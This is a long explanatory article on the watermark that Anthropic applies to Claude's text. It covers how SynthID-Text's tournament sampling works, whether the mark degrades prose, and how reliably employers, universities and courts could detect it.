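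All these odds assume that the tokens' scores are independent, and repetition breaks that assumption. When the same few tokens recur, so do their r values, and a chance match is counted each time. Fernandez and colleagues ran a million tests on unmarked Wikipedia text and found many more false positives (texts that a detector flags although the model had no part in them) than the usual statistics predicted. One ordinary article about thrips, a genus of insects, contained so many repeated line breaks that a related method put the odds of its score at one in 10^21. When the researchers counted each repeated run of tokens only once and used more exact statistics, the false positive rate almost exactly matched its theoretical value.

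### Facts and code

By the same arithmetic, factual writing carries less of a mark. Anthropic's example is "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia…", which only "Mathematica" can complete. The token after "2 + 2 =" is similar. Such tokens have a probability close to 1 and an excess close to 0. If only 25 of the 400 tokens in the illustration were free choices, the excess would fall to 12.5, which could easily happen by chance. It would then take 6,400 tokens to get back to 2.5 standard deviations. Proofread text also carries less of a mark, because most of the words are the person's own.

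Anthropic says code generally carries less of the watermark than prose, since much of it has to be exact, and names comments as a place where the watermark can act. Blopig took this to mean that the watermark in code is effectively only in the comments. Aaronson disagrees and thinks most code has plenty of room for it, because programmers can name variables and space lines in many ways, and can write c=a+b or c=b+a. A reader objected that models copy the conventions of the code they are given, that formatting software removes any freedom in spacing, and that most names are short.

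The reader's point about established projects is reasonable, and Aaronson is probably right about a program that Claude writes from scratch, but neither had measurements of Claude's code. Rajtmajer and Bogosavljević worried about watermarks in code they delivered to clients. Their risk would depend heavily on whether Claude had written whole files or patched existing ones, and on how much code they delivered at once.

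### The tournament in SynthID-Text

Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, a Google DeepMind method introduced in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024). As in Aaronson's scheme, a key and the preceding tokens generate the randomness, and a detector regenerates it later. The two schemes differ in how they choose each token.

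Each candidate token gets a series of zeros and ones instead of one number r, with one digit for each round of a knockout tournament. The system draws the contestants using the model's probabilities, so likelier tokens tend to enter more times. It pairs the contestants at random. In each pair, a contestant with a 1 for that round beats one with a 0, and the system breaks ties at random. The winners pair off again for the next round, which uses the next digit, until one token is left for the model to write.

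Raschka gives an example with three rounds and eight contestants. The model gives "gray" a 50% chance, "overcast" 30%, "gloomy" 15% and "cloudy" 5%, and the key assigns them the digits 101, 010, 001 and 100, respectively. "Gray" enters four times. In the first round it beats "overcast" in one match, loses a tie to "cloudy" in another, and is matched against itself in a third. In the second round one "gray" wins a tie against "cloudy", while the other loses to "overcast", whose second digit is 1. "Gray" wins the final because its third digit is 1 and that of "overcast" is 0. A detector that later finds "gray" in the same position looks up its digits and counts two ones out of three.

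The detector's simplest score is the average of these digits over the whole text. In unmarked text each digit is like a coin toss, so the average is close to one half. In marked text the average is higher, because words with ones tend to win matches. The score behaves much like Aaronson's as texts get longer, and it also depends on how many free choices the model had.

In most of their experiments, Dathathri and colleagues used 30 rounds and a calculation based on the last four tokens. Actually running a 30-round tournament would take more than a billion contestants for each token, but the system can skip the matches and compute their effect on the probabilities directly. *Simultaneous Inference for Watermark Proportions in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) gives the formula for one round. If a token has probability p and digit g, and s is the combined probability of all tokens whose digit is 1,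 the token's new probability is p × (1 + g − s).

Suppose "overcast" and "grey" start at 50% each and "overcast" gets the 1. Then s is 0.5, "overcast" rises to 75% and "grey" falls to 25%. If "overcast" gets the only 1 again in the next round, it rises to about 94%. If "grey" gets it instead, "overcast" falls to about 56% and "grey" rises to about 44%. Over many rounds, one of them ends up with nearly all the probability, so the key in effect determines which word is chosen.

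This also shows why extra rounds bring diminishing returns. Once a token has 94% of the probability, later rounds have little room to influence the choice. *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (2026) restates the underlying theorem from the SynthID supplement, which is that each round tends to concentrate the probabilities further, so the next one adds less to the watermark.

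Aaronson's scheme already let a detector work without rerunning the model, although Raschka credits the tournament with this. The tournament, developed by Dathathri and colleagues, improved detection from texts of the same length, especially when the model's word choices were fairly predictable. That matters for Claude because they note that word choice tends to be more predictable in larger and more advanced models, and that training on human feedback can narrow it further. The tournament slowed one of Google's open models only slightly, raising the time per token by 0.57%, from 15.527 to 15.615 milliseconds. Anthropic likewise calls the effect on Claude's speed negligible.

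### Variants that keep the probabilities and variants that shift them

SynthID-Text preserves the model's probabilities only if exactly two candidate tokens compete in each match. In the formula for a round, a token's digit g is equally likely to be 0 or 1 when the key is unknown, so it averages one half. The combined probability of the tokens with a 1, s, also averages one half. The two cancel on average, so the multiplier averages 1 and the token's probability p is unchanged on average. Dathathri and colleagues call this setting non-distortionary.

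With three contestants in each match, the cancellation fails. If one token has a 10% chance and another has 90%, the rarer token wins 10% of two-way matches, averaged over the possible digits, but 11.8% of three-way matches. This is because a single copy of the rarer token beats two copies of the common one when only the rarer token has a 1. As a result, the system writes unlikely words somewhat more often than the model would have. Dathathri and colleagues offer this as a distortionary setting, for cases where strong detection matters more than some loss of quality.

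The best-known method that shifts probabilities is the "green list", which Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023. The key divides the vocabulary into green and red tokens, and the system raises the score of every green token before the model chooses one. According to a reader of Aaronson's blog, a web page that Gruber had linked to demonstrated watermarking with a version of this method and barely mentioned that other methods leave the probabilities unchanged. A person who learned about watermarks there would reasonably conclude that Claude was going to choose worse words deliberately.

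The watermark preserves the probabilities for a single token only on average, over all the keys that Anthropic might have used. In practice the key is fixed, so if the same four tokens come up again, it favours the same next word again, which can push a text into repetitive loops. Stanford CRFM's *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) objected that both Aaronson's scheme and the green list systematically biased a model's output in this broader sense.

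SynthID-Text addresses this problem with what Dathathri and colleagues call repeated context masking. When the same preceding tokens have already appeared in a response, the system draws the next word without the watermark. The average then holds for a whole response as well as for single words. Separate responses to the same prompt can still resemble one another more than they would without a watermark, and preventing that too makes detection harder. Aaronson says that Christ, Gunn and Zamir later improved on his scheme so that, in a strict cryptographic sense, nobody without the key can distinguish marked output from unmarked.

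Anthropic almost certainly uses a non-distortionary setting, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, though it has not said so outright. It writes that the watermark "only changes the source of the randomness", which would be false of a green list or a three-way tournament. It also defends the quality of Claude's text by citing Google's tests, which Google ran on the non-distortionary setting.

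### How this differs from Pangram

Software such as Pangram is an AI-text classifier, which uses no key and guesses from style whether a machine wrote a text. Anthropic mentions two habits that such software can pick up, overuse of the construction "this isn't [X], it's [Y]" and of the word "quietly". A classifier can catch text from any model whose style it has learned, including models whose makers add no watermark. A watermark detector recognises only text from systems that used its key, so finding no watermark doesn't show that a person wrote the text.

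The watermark's errors are easier to control than a classifier's. Unmarked text has a known distribution of scores, at least once the detector accounts for repetition, so whoever runs it can choose in advance what rate of false positives to accept. The scores don't depend on writing style. Dathathri and colleagues note that classifiers do badly on kinds of text they were not trained on and may wrongly flag non-native speakers more often. They also found that SynthID-Text worked consistently across languages.

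The two methods also depend on opposite features of a model. According to an article about Pangram quoted by one of Aaronson's readers, the software detects the strong preferences that models acquire from modern training, and older models without them, such as GPT-2 and GPT-3, were the hardest to catch. A watermark needs places where the model has no strong preference. Training that makes Claude's style easier for a classifier to recognise may therefore leave less room for the watermark. Anyone checking whether a text is AI-generated has good reason to try both methods.

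### What Anthropic has not published

In December, Anthropic was still promising more detailed technical guidance. Stellman (2026), in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*, noted in November that most people could not test for the mark, so they could not work out the missing details by experiment either. Anthropic had not disclosed:

- how many rounds its tournament has, or how many contestants meet in each match;
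- how many preceding tokens feed the calculation. Anthropic says "a few words". A short window survives editing better, but Fernandez and colleagues found that it makes a model repeat itself more;
- whether it masks repeated contexts when Claude writes, and skips them when the detector scores a text;
- how the detector computes its score, where the threshold lies and how often it flags unmarked text. Blopig would like to see that rate for scientific papers in particular, with their boilerplate and citation lists;
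- how many free choices a typical page of Claude's prose contains. Every's probabilities for the weather sentence are made up for this reason;
- whether all models share one key, and how often Anthropic changes it.

The scoring method affects whether a limit on false positives can be guaranteed. Dathathri and colleagues mostly used a detector that learns from examples and outputs the probability that a text carries the mark. *TextSeal* (2026) rejects that design because no threshold on such a probability can guarantee, say, at most one false accusation in 10,000 documents. A weighted average of the tournament digits can be turned into a proper statistical test. If Anthropic uses the learned detector, it has to measure the false-positive rate on real text, and outsiders would need to see the measurements.

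Users also have to take Anthropic's word that the watermark cannot identify them, because the technique itself does not rule this out. Fernandez and colleagues simulated a system that gives each user a separate key. With 1,000 possible users and a false-positive rate of one in a million, it traced about half of the texts, which averaged only 149 tokens, to the right person. Anthropic says its watermark and key contain nothing about the user, the organisation or the chat, and there is no evidence to the contrary. Aaronson thought a watermark could at least record which model wrote the text, and perhaps a timestamp.

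It is also odd that Anthropic makes an exception for the six oldest models, whose watermark may fail when a developer changes settings such as the temperature. A temperature of zero would defeat the watermark, because the model then always takes the most likely token. Aaronson, in *Theory and AI Alignment*, therefore describes his scheme as working at a nonzero temperature. But Dathathri and colleagues designed SynthID-Text to work at every temperature above zero, and with any top_k of at least 2. Anthropic's warning covers every non-default value, so the weakness presumably comes from how Anthropic added the watermark to those models, which it has not explained.

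## Whether the watermark makes the writing worse

John Gruber complained that Anthropic was about to make Claude's writing worse on purpose. He had never used Claude, and in Daring Fireball's *Follow-Up Thoughts on Watermarking Schemes for AI-Generated Text* (2026) he says he doesn't let AI write even a text message for him. But he reads chatbots' answers every day and wants them to be well written. If he was right, a customer who didn't care who might run a detector could still reasonably cancel.

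### The argument that it must

Gruber wrote on 11 August, in Daring Fireball's *Anthropic Posts ‘How Claude Marks AI-Generated Content’ Without Explaining*, that he expects a tool that writes for him to choose the best words it can. In a long essay there a few days later, he argued that no two synonyms mean exactly the same thing. "He leaped at the chance" is close to "He jumped at the opportunity", but a good writer would have a reason to prefer one. Gruber accepts that a model will sometimes miss the best word because finding it would take too long or cost too much, since he benefits from speed and low prices too, but he gets nothing from a watermark. He wrote that the secret key must sometimes promote a weaker word over the best one, so "by definition it must make text worse", and the only question is how much.

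Google's explanation of its watermark annoyed Gruber further. Google uses the sentence "My favorite tropical fruits are mango and…", which a model is more likely to finish with "bananas" than "airplanes". Gruber replied that the choice that matters is between bananas and pineapple. Both are tropical fruits, but different ones, and a reader can no longer tell whether the model wrote "bananas" because it suited the sentence or because of the watermark's key.

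The journalism academic Jeff Jarvis took similar offence at Anthropic's sentence about grey and overcast weather. "Anthropic declares words fungible, language random, choice meaningless," he wrote, as quoted by 404 Media. 404 Media and Gruber both noticed that Anthropic says code often has to be exact but treats different words in prose as equally good. Gruber took this to mean the company values precision in code but not in prose.

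### Why a secret key doesn't favour worse words

Aaronson and Mowshowitz reply that there was no single best version for the watermark to spoil, because Claude already drew its words at random. Any response was one of an enormous number it might have written, most of them about equally good. Mowshowitz grants that a watermark would have to make the text worse if the model always gave the same answer.

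Alex Meiburg, a reader of Aaronson's blog, explains this without mathematics. In his example, two copies of a model each draft the next sentence, and a coin toss decides which draft to keep. The result is as good as if one copy had worked alone. A secret rule then replaces the coin, using the previous sentence to decide whether to keep the draft with an odd or an even number of words. Somebody who knows the rule can look for it in a long text, but the reader still gets a draft that the coin might have picked. Sentences with an even number of words might be slightly worse, so a real scheme needs a rule complicated enough to have no connection with quality.

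The argument also holds when one word is better than the other. If Claude would choose the worse word one time in ten without a watermark, it will still choose it one time in ten, averaged over the possible keys, with a watermark that preserves the probabilities. If the scheme also preserves the probabilities of whole responses, the average quality stays the same by any standard, including Gruber's.

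Gruber's essay described the green list, which shifts the probabilities. If a green list doubled the weight of a random half of the vocabulary, the worse word in this example would appear about 10.9% of the time. Gruber's "by definition" claim is therefore reasonable for that scheme, though the loss is small. The claim doesn't apply to Claude's watermark, which almost certainly preserves the probabilities.

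In his follow-up, Gruber said he already knew that models choose words partly at random, and that a model which always takes its top word writes dull, repetitive prose. But he argued that this randomness is there to improve the text, whereas a watermark's randomness serves another purpose and so probably makes the text slightly worse. Gruber confuses the variety in word choice with the random numbers that produce it. Prose improves because the model sometimes takes its second or third choice, but the numbers that determine when it does so are unrelated to writing quality, even without a watermark. Another of Aaronson's readers points out that AI companies almost certainly generate these numbers with a formula already, because that is faster than using true randomness.

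Gruber's friend Daniel Jalkut gave a looser version of the reply in Bitsplitting's *AI Can’t Adulterate its Own Writing*. He wrote that all the candidate words are acceptable to the model, so favouring one is as likely to improve the text as to harm it. That doesn't hold for watermarks in general. A green list boosts unlikely words on average, and those are presumably worse on average, since the model is trained to avoid them. Jalkut's conclusion is right for Claude only because its watermark doesn't favour unlikely words.

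The comparison with code doesn't help Gruber much either. If Claude's word choices were as predictable in an essay as they often are in code, the essay would carry hardly any watermark. But even without a watermark, Claude might well write "grey" on one run and "overcast" on the next. Gruber is really objecting that Claude treats such words as interchangeable, which it did before the watermark.

He does have a fair complaint about Anthropic's wording. Its help page states that the watermark "doesn't change the meaning, quality, or readability of Claude’s response", and the sentence was still there in late autumn. This can be false for any single response, since Claude might have recommended pineapple with a different key. The August post's claim of no "practical impact" on quality or content is easier to defend.

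### What readers noticed in tests

A proof about probabilities doesn't guarantee that a company has programmed its watermark correctly, so tests with real readers are still useful. Dathathri and colleagues ran the largest one on Google's Gemini. They sent a random share of users' queries to a watermarked model and an equal number to an unwatermarked one, then compared the ratings on about 20 million responses. As a share of all ratings, thumbs-up were 0.01% higher for the watermarked model and thumbs-down were 0.02% lower. Chance could easily explain both differences.

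Gruber called these figures worthless as a measure of prose, because nobody gives an answer a thumbs-down for choosing bananas over pineapple. 404 Media doubted that people who ask a chatbot for text are good judges of writing. Google counted only rated responses, and most users rarely rate them, so there must have been far fewer than 20 million judgments. The critics are right that the figures are weak evidence about word choice, but they are good evidence that the watermark didn't cause obvious problems in Gemini's answers.

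The same researchers ran a smaller study in which human raters compared watermarked and unwatermarked answers to 3,000 questions side by side. The questions came from ELI5, a collection of questions that call for explanations several sentences long. Gemma 7B-IT, a small open model from Google, wrote the answers. The raters showed no significant preference on grammar and coherence, relevance, correctness, helpfulness or overall quality, whether or not the researchers counted ties.

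404 Media compared sample answers from the study and found "respiratory failure" in one version and "cessation of breathing" in the other. An unwatermarked model could plausibly have written either phrase, so the difference is not evidence of harm. Gruber wrote that if watermarks did no damage, their advocates would show examples to prove it. No pair of examples could prove that either, because two answers can differ in wording without a watermark.

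Gruber also suspected that Gemini's users missed the damage because its prose was already second-rate. That suspicion is harder to dismiss for Gemma, a much weaker model than today's Claude. The only evidence about Claude itself is Anthropic's statement that internal tests found no effect on content, creativity or readability. The company published no figures and did not describe the tests.

Meta ran a stronger test of human preferences in 2026, reported in *TextSeal*. Meta's watermark uses Aaronson's method with two keys instead of one, so the result applies to Claude only indirectly. The researchers collected 6,000 pairs of answers, with 2,000 in English and 1,000 each in Arabic, Chinese, Hindi and Japanese. Three annotators read each pair without knowing which answer was watermarked. All had postgraduate education, native-level fluency and at least two years' experience.

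| Language | Preferred watermarked | Preferred unwatermarked | Ties |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 124 | 146 | 1,730 |
| Arabic | 201 | 181 | 618 |
| Chinese | 84 | 74 | 842 |
| Hindi | 91 | 89 | 820 |
| Japanese | 143 | 130 | 727 |
| All | 643 | 620 | 4,737 |

The watermarked answers did slightly worse in English, but chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in five. Meta's researchers also tested whether they could rule out a difference of more than 5 percentage points, the margin they had chosen, which takes stronger evidence than failing to find a difference. The 90% confidence interval for the overall gap was well within that margin, running from 0.6 points against the watermark to 1.4 points in its favour. The Arabic results on their own narrowly failed the test.

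Meta's annotators were closer to the careful readers 404 Media had in mind, although Meta was testing its own invention. Both rater studies used answers to questions, and neither had experienced editors judge fiction or speeches, where a slight difference in tone would matter most. Mowshowitz also quotes one sceptic, SE Gyges, who ran a test under conditions chosen to be as unfavourable as possible, decided that their original criticism was probably wrong and deleted it.

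### Where a loss could still remain

The mathematical guarantee holds on average over all possible keys, but a company has to use a particular key, and an unlucky one could affect many answers.

Meta's results on code may be an example. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, the model's score fell from 97.0% to 93.3% with the watermark on, and from 98.2% to 94.5% at a higher temperature. Wherever only the watermarked answer failed, the cause was a missing line that imports a standard component, not faulty reasoning. The key may have favoured starting the function immediately after the few tokens that usually open a block of code. Meta reran some of its benchmarks with other keys and random seeds and found that the scores varied by about as much anyway. This suggests that watermarks don't harm code in general, but a company that uses one key for everybody should check that key.

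In another Meta test, a different model wrote about 16% more reasoning before its answers when the watermark was on, although the answers were hardly longer. Meta attributes this to chance. That may be right, but the increase appeared in all five languages, so the test is worth repeating. Extra reasoning would cost money even if the final prose were just as good.

Readers who compare one marked answer with one unmarked answer also can't notice the reduced variety between responses. Someone who asks Claude for a slogan ten times, or regenerates a paragraph they dislike, might get good replies that are too much alike. This seems a more practical worry for a working writer than the choice between "grey" and "overcast", but Gruber and 404 Media concentrated on individual words.

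### What the critics conceded, and what they didn't

Gruber softened his claim about quality within days. In the follow-up, he said it was possible, though "highly unlikely", that watermarks leave prose unharmed, and that he was open to being proven wrong. Reece (2026), another blogger, listed the quality criticism as "Worse quality (maybe)" in his 18 August summary of the criticisms.

Aaronson called Gruber an "ignoramus", at least on this topic, and accused him of dismissing a technical literature after about a minute's thought. One of Gruber's longtime readers defended him in the comments as someone who publicly admits his mistakes, and sent Gruber a link to the discussion. Gruber did not retract his criticism in the next few days. On 23 August, Gruber (2026) wrote in *Linked List* that he would have written the same things even if the EU had no AI rules.

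404 Media's writer started out angry that Anthropic was interfering with Claude's output, but realised while writing that the real problem was AI-generated text altogether. Moren took a similar view in *LLMs aren't writing*. If a correct word existed, he asked, wouldn't the model choose it every time? He would even welcome a watermark that made AI text worse, because more people might then write for themselves. Gruber replied that he cares about the words as a reader, whether or not the model can care about them. That is reasonable, since a clumsy explanation wastes the reader's time whoever or whatever produced it. The mathematics shows that a watermark of this kind leaves machine prose about as good or as bad, on average, as it was before, but it can't be used to judge whether that prose is any good.

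Gruber also said he would object even if the prose didn't suffer, because the companies apply the mark behind users' backs and hold the keys needed to check for it. M.G. Siegler, who writes the newsletter Spyglass, objected that Anthropic would alter even text that people read inside Claude and never copy anywhere. He thought the manipulation was worse if nobody noticed it.

A public detector would partly address this objection, because users could check for the mark themselves. It wouldn't satisfy customers like Eleanor Berger, who object to any change in the text that isn't for their benefit, and neither would any proof about average quality.

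## Whether an employer or university could find out

Many of the people who cancelled in August worried less about Claude's prose than about a client or lecturer testing their work. A test can expose them only if the text contains enough of Claude's wording for the detector to pick up, and if someone who cares about the result has access to the detector. In 2026 the second condition was usually harder to meet.

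### Essays, edits, code and emails

Anthropic's help page and its post of 14 August appear inconsistent about proofreading. Anthropic warns on the help page that text can carry a mark even if Claude only proofread, translated or summarised somebody else's work, but says in the post that a handful of corrections to grammar and punctuation "might be too few to register".

Claude often proofreads an essay by writing the whole thing out again with the watermark on, but only its corrections can leave a trace of the watermark.

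If Claude freely chose 20 tokens in a 1,600-token draft, the expected excess is 10, because an even choice between two words adds half a point on average to the score described earlier. The standard deviation for a text of that length is 40, so an excess of 10 is too small to detect. Even if every correction had been an open choice among four equally good words, the excess would only be about 22.

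The table applies the same arithmetic to other kinds of text. The lengths and numbers of free choices are made up, and Anthropic's detector may do better than this simple score.

| Text | Tokens | Free choices | Expected excess | Standard deviation | Excess in standard deviations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Essay written by Claude | 1,600 | 400 | 200 | 40 | 5 |
| Translation by Claude | 1,600 | 240 | 120 | 40 | 3 |
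| Heavy edit of a person's draft | 1,600 | 160 | 80 | 40 | 2 |
| Proofread draft | 1,600 | 20 | 10 | 40 | 0.25 |
| New program written by Claude | 6,400 | 400 | 200 | 80 | 2.5 |
| Small patch to existing code | 400 | 25 | 12.5 | 20 | 0.6 |
| Short email written by Claude | 120 | 30 | 15 | 11 | 1.4 |

The essay is the easiest to detect. Claude also chooses every word of a translation, but it probably has fewer choices because the original fixes the meaning. The help page describes translation as a way to both add and remove a watermark. If Claude translates a Spanish report into English, the English carries the watermark. If another program then translates that English into German, the German words no longer match the key.

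The heavy edit is hard to judge. About one unmarked text in 40 would score two standard deviations above average by chance, so an examiner couldn't fairly conclude much from that score. But if a user asks Claude to "polish" a draft, it may rewrite almost every sentence, which makes the result close to the essay in the first row. For people who say they only use Claude for proofreading, the chance of detection could therefore vary widely, depending on what they ask for and how much of the result they keep.

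Some professional advice published after the announcement overstated the risk to people who use Claude only for proofreading. *AI Watermarking and Expert Evidence*, written for expert witnesses by the Academy of Experts, suggests that a paragraph could conceivably carry the mark whether Claude wrote it from scratch or corrected three grammatical errors in it. *Claude Leaves a Mark*, from the American law firm Holland & Hart, tells lawyers much the same about a brief they send to Claude only for grammar. Both are correct about where Anthropic applies the watermark, but no detector of this kind could find three corrections in a paragraph.

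A freelance developer who delivers a small patch is also unlikely to be found out. Whole programs are riskier, and a client who has received a year's worth of Claude's code could test it all together.

Evidence from emails also adds up. One 120-token email is too short to test, and the EU Code doesn't require a watermark on text that short. Twenty such emails from the same person total 2,400 tokens. On the table's assumptions, they would show an excess of about six standard deviations if Claude wrote them all, or about three if it wrote half. An employer with access to the detector and many of an employee's emails could therefore find evidence that Claude wrote some of them.

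Mixing Claude's text with a person's own writing makes the mark harder to detect. If a student writes 1,200 tokens and pastes in a 400-token paragraph by Claude, the paragraph's excess of 50 is 2.5 standard deviations when tested alone but only 1.25 in the full essay. An examiner could test each quarter of the essay separately, but an unmarked essay would then have four chances to exceed the threshold. With the threshold at 2.5 standard deviations, about 3% of unmarked essays would exceed it in at least one quarter.

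Editing Claude's text by hand weakens the watermark more than the number of changed words suggests. If Anthropic calculates each choice from the last four tokens, as Google did in most of its experiments, replacing one token spoils the match for that token and the next four. A hundred scattered replacements in the 1,600-token essay would affect up to 500 tokens and reduce the excess from 5 standard deviations to about 3.4. This fits Anthropic's statement that light editing probably won't remove the watermark completely. Changing every fifth token would remove nearly all of it, but many people would find that harder than writing the essay themselves.

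### Who can run the detector

By 3 December Anthropic had a detector in private preview and listed regulators, law enforcement, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups among those eligible. It also gave access to "select enterprises" that need to check marks on their own Claude output to comply with the AI Act. Anthropic had earlier offered this access to "enterprises", without "select".

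An ordinary employer or client is on neither list, so a manager who suspects that Claude wrote a report can't submit it for a check, and a client can't submit a consultant's work. The public tool described in Anthropic's *Check if a file was made with Claude* reads only the Content Credentials attached to images and other files. A company with access for its own compliance could in practice paste in an applicant's cover letter, but Anthropic doesn't grant access for that purpose.

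The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) requires signatories to give educational institutions free access to their detectors, with no limit on the number of requests. Signatories may still verify who is applying, so a single lecturer may not be able to test an essay immediately. Anthropic also hasn't said whether universities outside the EU qualify. Still, a student has more reason than an employee to think that somebody could run the test now.

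The restriction on everybody else is meant to be temporary. Under the Code's general rule, people exposed to AI-generated content should be able to check it, which would include a client reading a report. Signatories may limit access for plain text because its watermarks are less reliable and may produce misleading results, but only until better detectors are established. They must also make their detectors work with one another's, at least in a basic way, by 2 February 2027, though that requirement doesn't itself give the public access to the text detector.

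Work that freelancers have already delivered could also be tested later. If a signatory replaces its detector, the Code requires the new one to recognise content marked earlier. A client who can't use the detector during the private preview could therefore gain access years later and test a report that a consultant wrote with Claude in October 2026.

In the meantime, an employer can check text with an AI-text classifier such as Pangram. Axios reported in August that Substack had built Pangram's software into its platform and that LinkedIn was testing a "seems like AI slop" button. A user who left Claude to avoid exposure would still face these tools.

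### Whether Google's detector is open

Accounts of Google's detector conflict. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that Gemini's text watermark had a public detector, while akesha described a waitlist for journalists in *A watermark is not proof*. On 7 October, Simons (2026) reported in Android Authority that anyone could now use the detector, in an article titled *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*.

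Simons is right about the current portal, which Google opened to everyone that day (Kohli, 2026, *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*), but it checks pictures, video and audio, not text. Google's staff confirmed in a thread on the company's developer forum, *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking*, that no public or self-service tool could verify the watermark in text from the Gemini API. Google has released an open-source text detector, but it works only for people who run their own model with their own keys. Google was also developing a text-checking service for its cloud customers, with no release date.

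Google's older pages explain some of the confusion. In its 2025 launch post, *SynthID Detector*, Google invited journalists, media professionals and researchers to join a waitlist. A later version of Google DeepMind's *SynthID* page still listed a "text snippet" among the things a user could upload. In the forum thread, a Google representative first told developers that text from the API had no watermark, then apologised and said that it did. The developers had no way to test either answer.

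There was no public detector for Gemini's text at the time of the August protests, which weakens Mowshowitz's argument that Gemini users had as much reason to worry as Claude users.

### False alarms

Anthropic hasn't published its detector's rates of false positives or missed texts. The Code of Practice requires signatories to measure their detectors' accuracy on content of different lengths and kinds and to report the results, but not to publish them. Anthropic presumably has these figures, and a university using the preview would want to see them before accusing anyone.

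The next table gives the results for the 1,600-token essay at three possible thresholds, assuming that the tokens' scores are independent and that the detector handles repeated phrases properly.

| Threshold, in standard deviations | Human essays flagged, out of 10,000 | Claude's essays flagged, out of 100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2.5 | About 70 | About 99 |
| 4 | About 0.5 | About 83 |
| 5 | Fewer than 0.01 | About 50 |

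The first row would be roughly 60 instead of 70 if the scores followed a bell curve, but it is higher because they have a slightly longer upper tail. At a threshold of 5, a university would almost never accuse an innocent student, but it would miss half of the essays Claude wrote in full and nearly all the edited ones.

The chance that a flagged student is innocent also depends on how many students use Claude. Suppose a university tests 10,000 essays at the lowest threshold and Claude wrote 1,000 of them. The detector flags about 990 of those and about 63 of the others, so 6% of the flagged students are innocent. If Claude wrote only 100 of the essays, the same detector flags about 99 of those and 69 of the others, so about 40% of the flagged students are innocent.

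The Code lets users download a detection result as a digitally signed record with a timestamp and a digital fingerprint of the text. An employer or university could add this record to a disciplinary file. It may look conclusive, but it proves only that the detector returned that result for that text.

### What a detected or missing mark proves

A detected mark is evidence that Claude probably processed at least part of a text. Anthropic says that it can't distinguish "Claude wrote this" from "Claude heavily edited this". *LLM watermarks will be everywhere soon. Here's what you need to know* (Bergmann, 2026), written for IBM, suggests that the strength of the mark might indicate how much Claude contributed. This is a rough indication at best, because a factual report that Claude wrote in full may have as few free choices as an opinion piece that it half rewrote, in which case the two would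 get similar scores.

The person who submitted the text may not have used Claude. Artificial Lawyer's *Claude’s Watermarks and their Legal Sector Impact* (2026) gives the example of a lawyer who copies AI-written passages from an old contract into a new one. The same could happen to a journalist who quotes a long press release, or to an employee who reuses a colleague's template.

The watermark doesn't identify the user, according to Anthropic. This protects somebody who posts anonymously or leaks a document, but it does little to help a student, because the university already knows who handed in the essay.

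A missing watermark doesn't prove that a person wrote the text. Another company's model may have written it, or a Claude model may have written it before Anthropic added the watermark to that model. The text may also be too short or too heavily rewritten for the watermark to be detected. At most, a missing watermark is evidence against the specific suspicion that a student copied a long essay unchanged from a current Claude model.

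People can also remove the mark deliberately. Duke Kunshan University's *AI × Learning* (2026) describes tests by Alex Cui, chief technology officer of GPTZero, which makes a competing kind of detector. He found that watermarks do not survive heavy paraphrasing or a complete human rewrite. Cui also pointed out that making a detector public helps people train tools to defeat it, but keeping it private means outsiders don't test it.

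Edwards expects consumer authorities and copyright lawyers to treat evidence that somebody used a watermark-removal tool as "quite a smoking gun". A student who had Claude fix some grammar, which the university might have allowed, could look much guiltier after running the essay through such a tool. Edwards also expects lawyers to cite these tools to question whether watermarks prove anything.

### What universities and professions decided

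Universities had already run into problems with AI-text classifiers. According to an Inside Higher Ed report summarised by Duke Kunshan University, Yale, Vanderbilt, Johns Hopkins and Indiana now discourage or forbid staff from using a classifier's output as the only evidence of cheating. At least a dozen universities, including Northwestern, Georgetown and NYU, have turned off the AI detector in Turnitin, a widely used plagiarism checker. They cited false positives and bias against non-native English speakers. Yale's teaching centre said it wanted to avoid a "cat and mouse game".

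The complaint about bias doesn't directly apply to watermarks, because a watermark detector's score doesn't depend on the writer's style. But students who write in a second language may have more reason to ask Claude to translate or rephrase their work, so they could be flagged more often, even where their university permits that kind of help. Such a flag would be harder to appeal than a classifier's mistake, because Claude would in fact have processed the text.

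Duke Kunshan's newsletter told staff that a detected watermark did not by itself prove misconduct, and recommended that the university's academic-integrity rules explain what watermarks can and cannot prove. It also reported Gallup figures from October 2025 in which 54% of students used AI at least weekly to edit their writing and 36% to write papers. A university that detects a watermark therefore can't assume the student used AI to write the paper rather than edit it, although light edits would rarely trigger the detector.

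Some universities provide Claude to their students. Washington University in St. Louis, for example, gives students on its Danforth campus a free subscription once they complete a course module on AI. A watermark in one of their essays can be evidence of misconduct only if the assignment's rules prohibited how the student used Claude.

Some American judges require lawyers to disclose any AI assistance with a filing, while others only want them to certify that they have checked the authorities and facts, according to the law firm Holland & Hart. Under the stricter rule, a lawyer who had Claude polish a brief could be in breach even if every argument was their own. The firm says watermarks could become "an audit tool, but not an authorship test" and advises lawyers to keep records of how they use AI. It also quotes Mauro Messias, a lawyer and engineer, who expects the watermark to get lawyers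 in trouble. He points out that the legal products Harvey and Legora use Claude, so a lawyer may produce marked text without ever opening Claude itself. Artificial Lawyer, by contrast, thought that in most cases lawyers wouldn't mind a court or client knowing they had used AI.

The Academy of Experts expects cross-examiners to start asking expert witnesses how they used Claude when a report contains a mark. Claude might have corrected the grammar, or it might have suggested the opinion. The mark can't show which, but it gives the other side a reason to ask. An honest expert with good records should have little trouble answering, but even being asked is dangerous for somebody who has told a client or court that they used no AI.

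Employers seem to have said much less in public, which isn't surprising since most of them can't use the detector. With so little said, employees have to guess how their own employer would react to a mark.

### The objection that the mark treats authorship as all or nothing

Guillaume Meyer, a developer, released a tool in August that he says removes Claude's watermark. According to Edwards, Meyer says he did it because he dislikes how the watermark works, not to help people commit fraud. He and many small-business users object that a person who wrote most of a text gets the same label as somebody who wrote none of it.

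Edwards replies that Anthropic never claimed the mark meant that AI wrote the whole text. She advises anybody whose reputation a Claude watermark would destroy to avoid using Claude even for part of a text.

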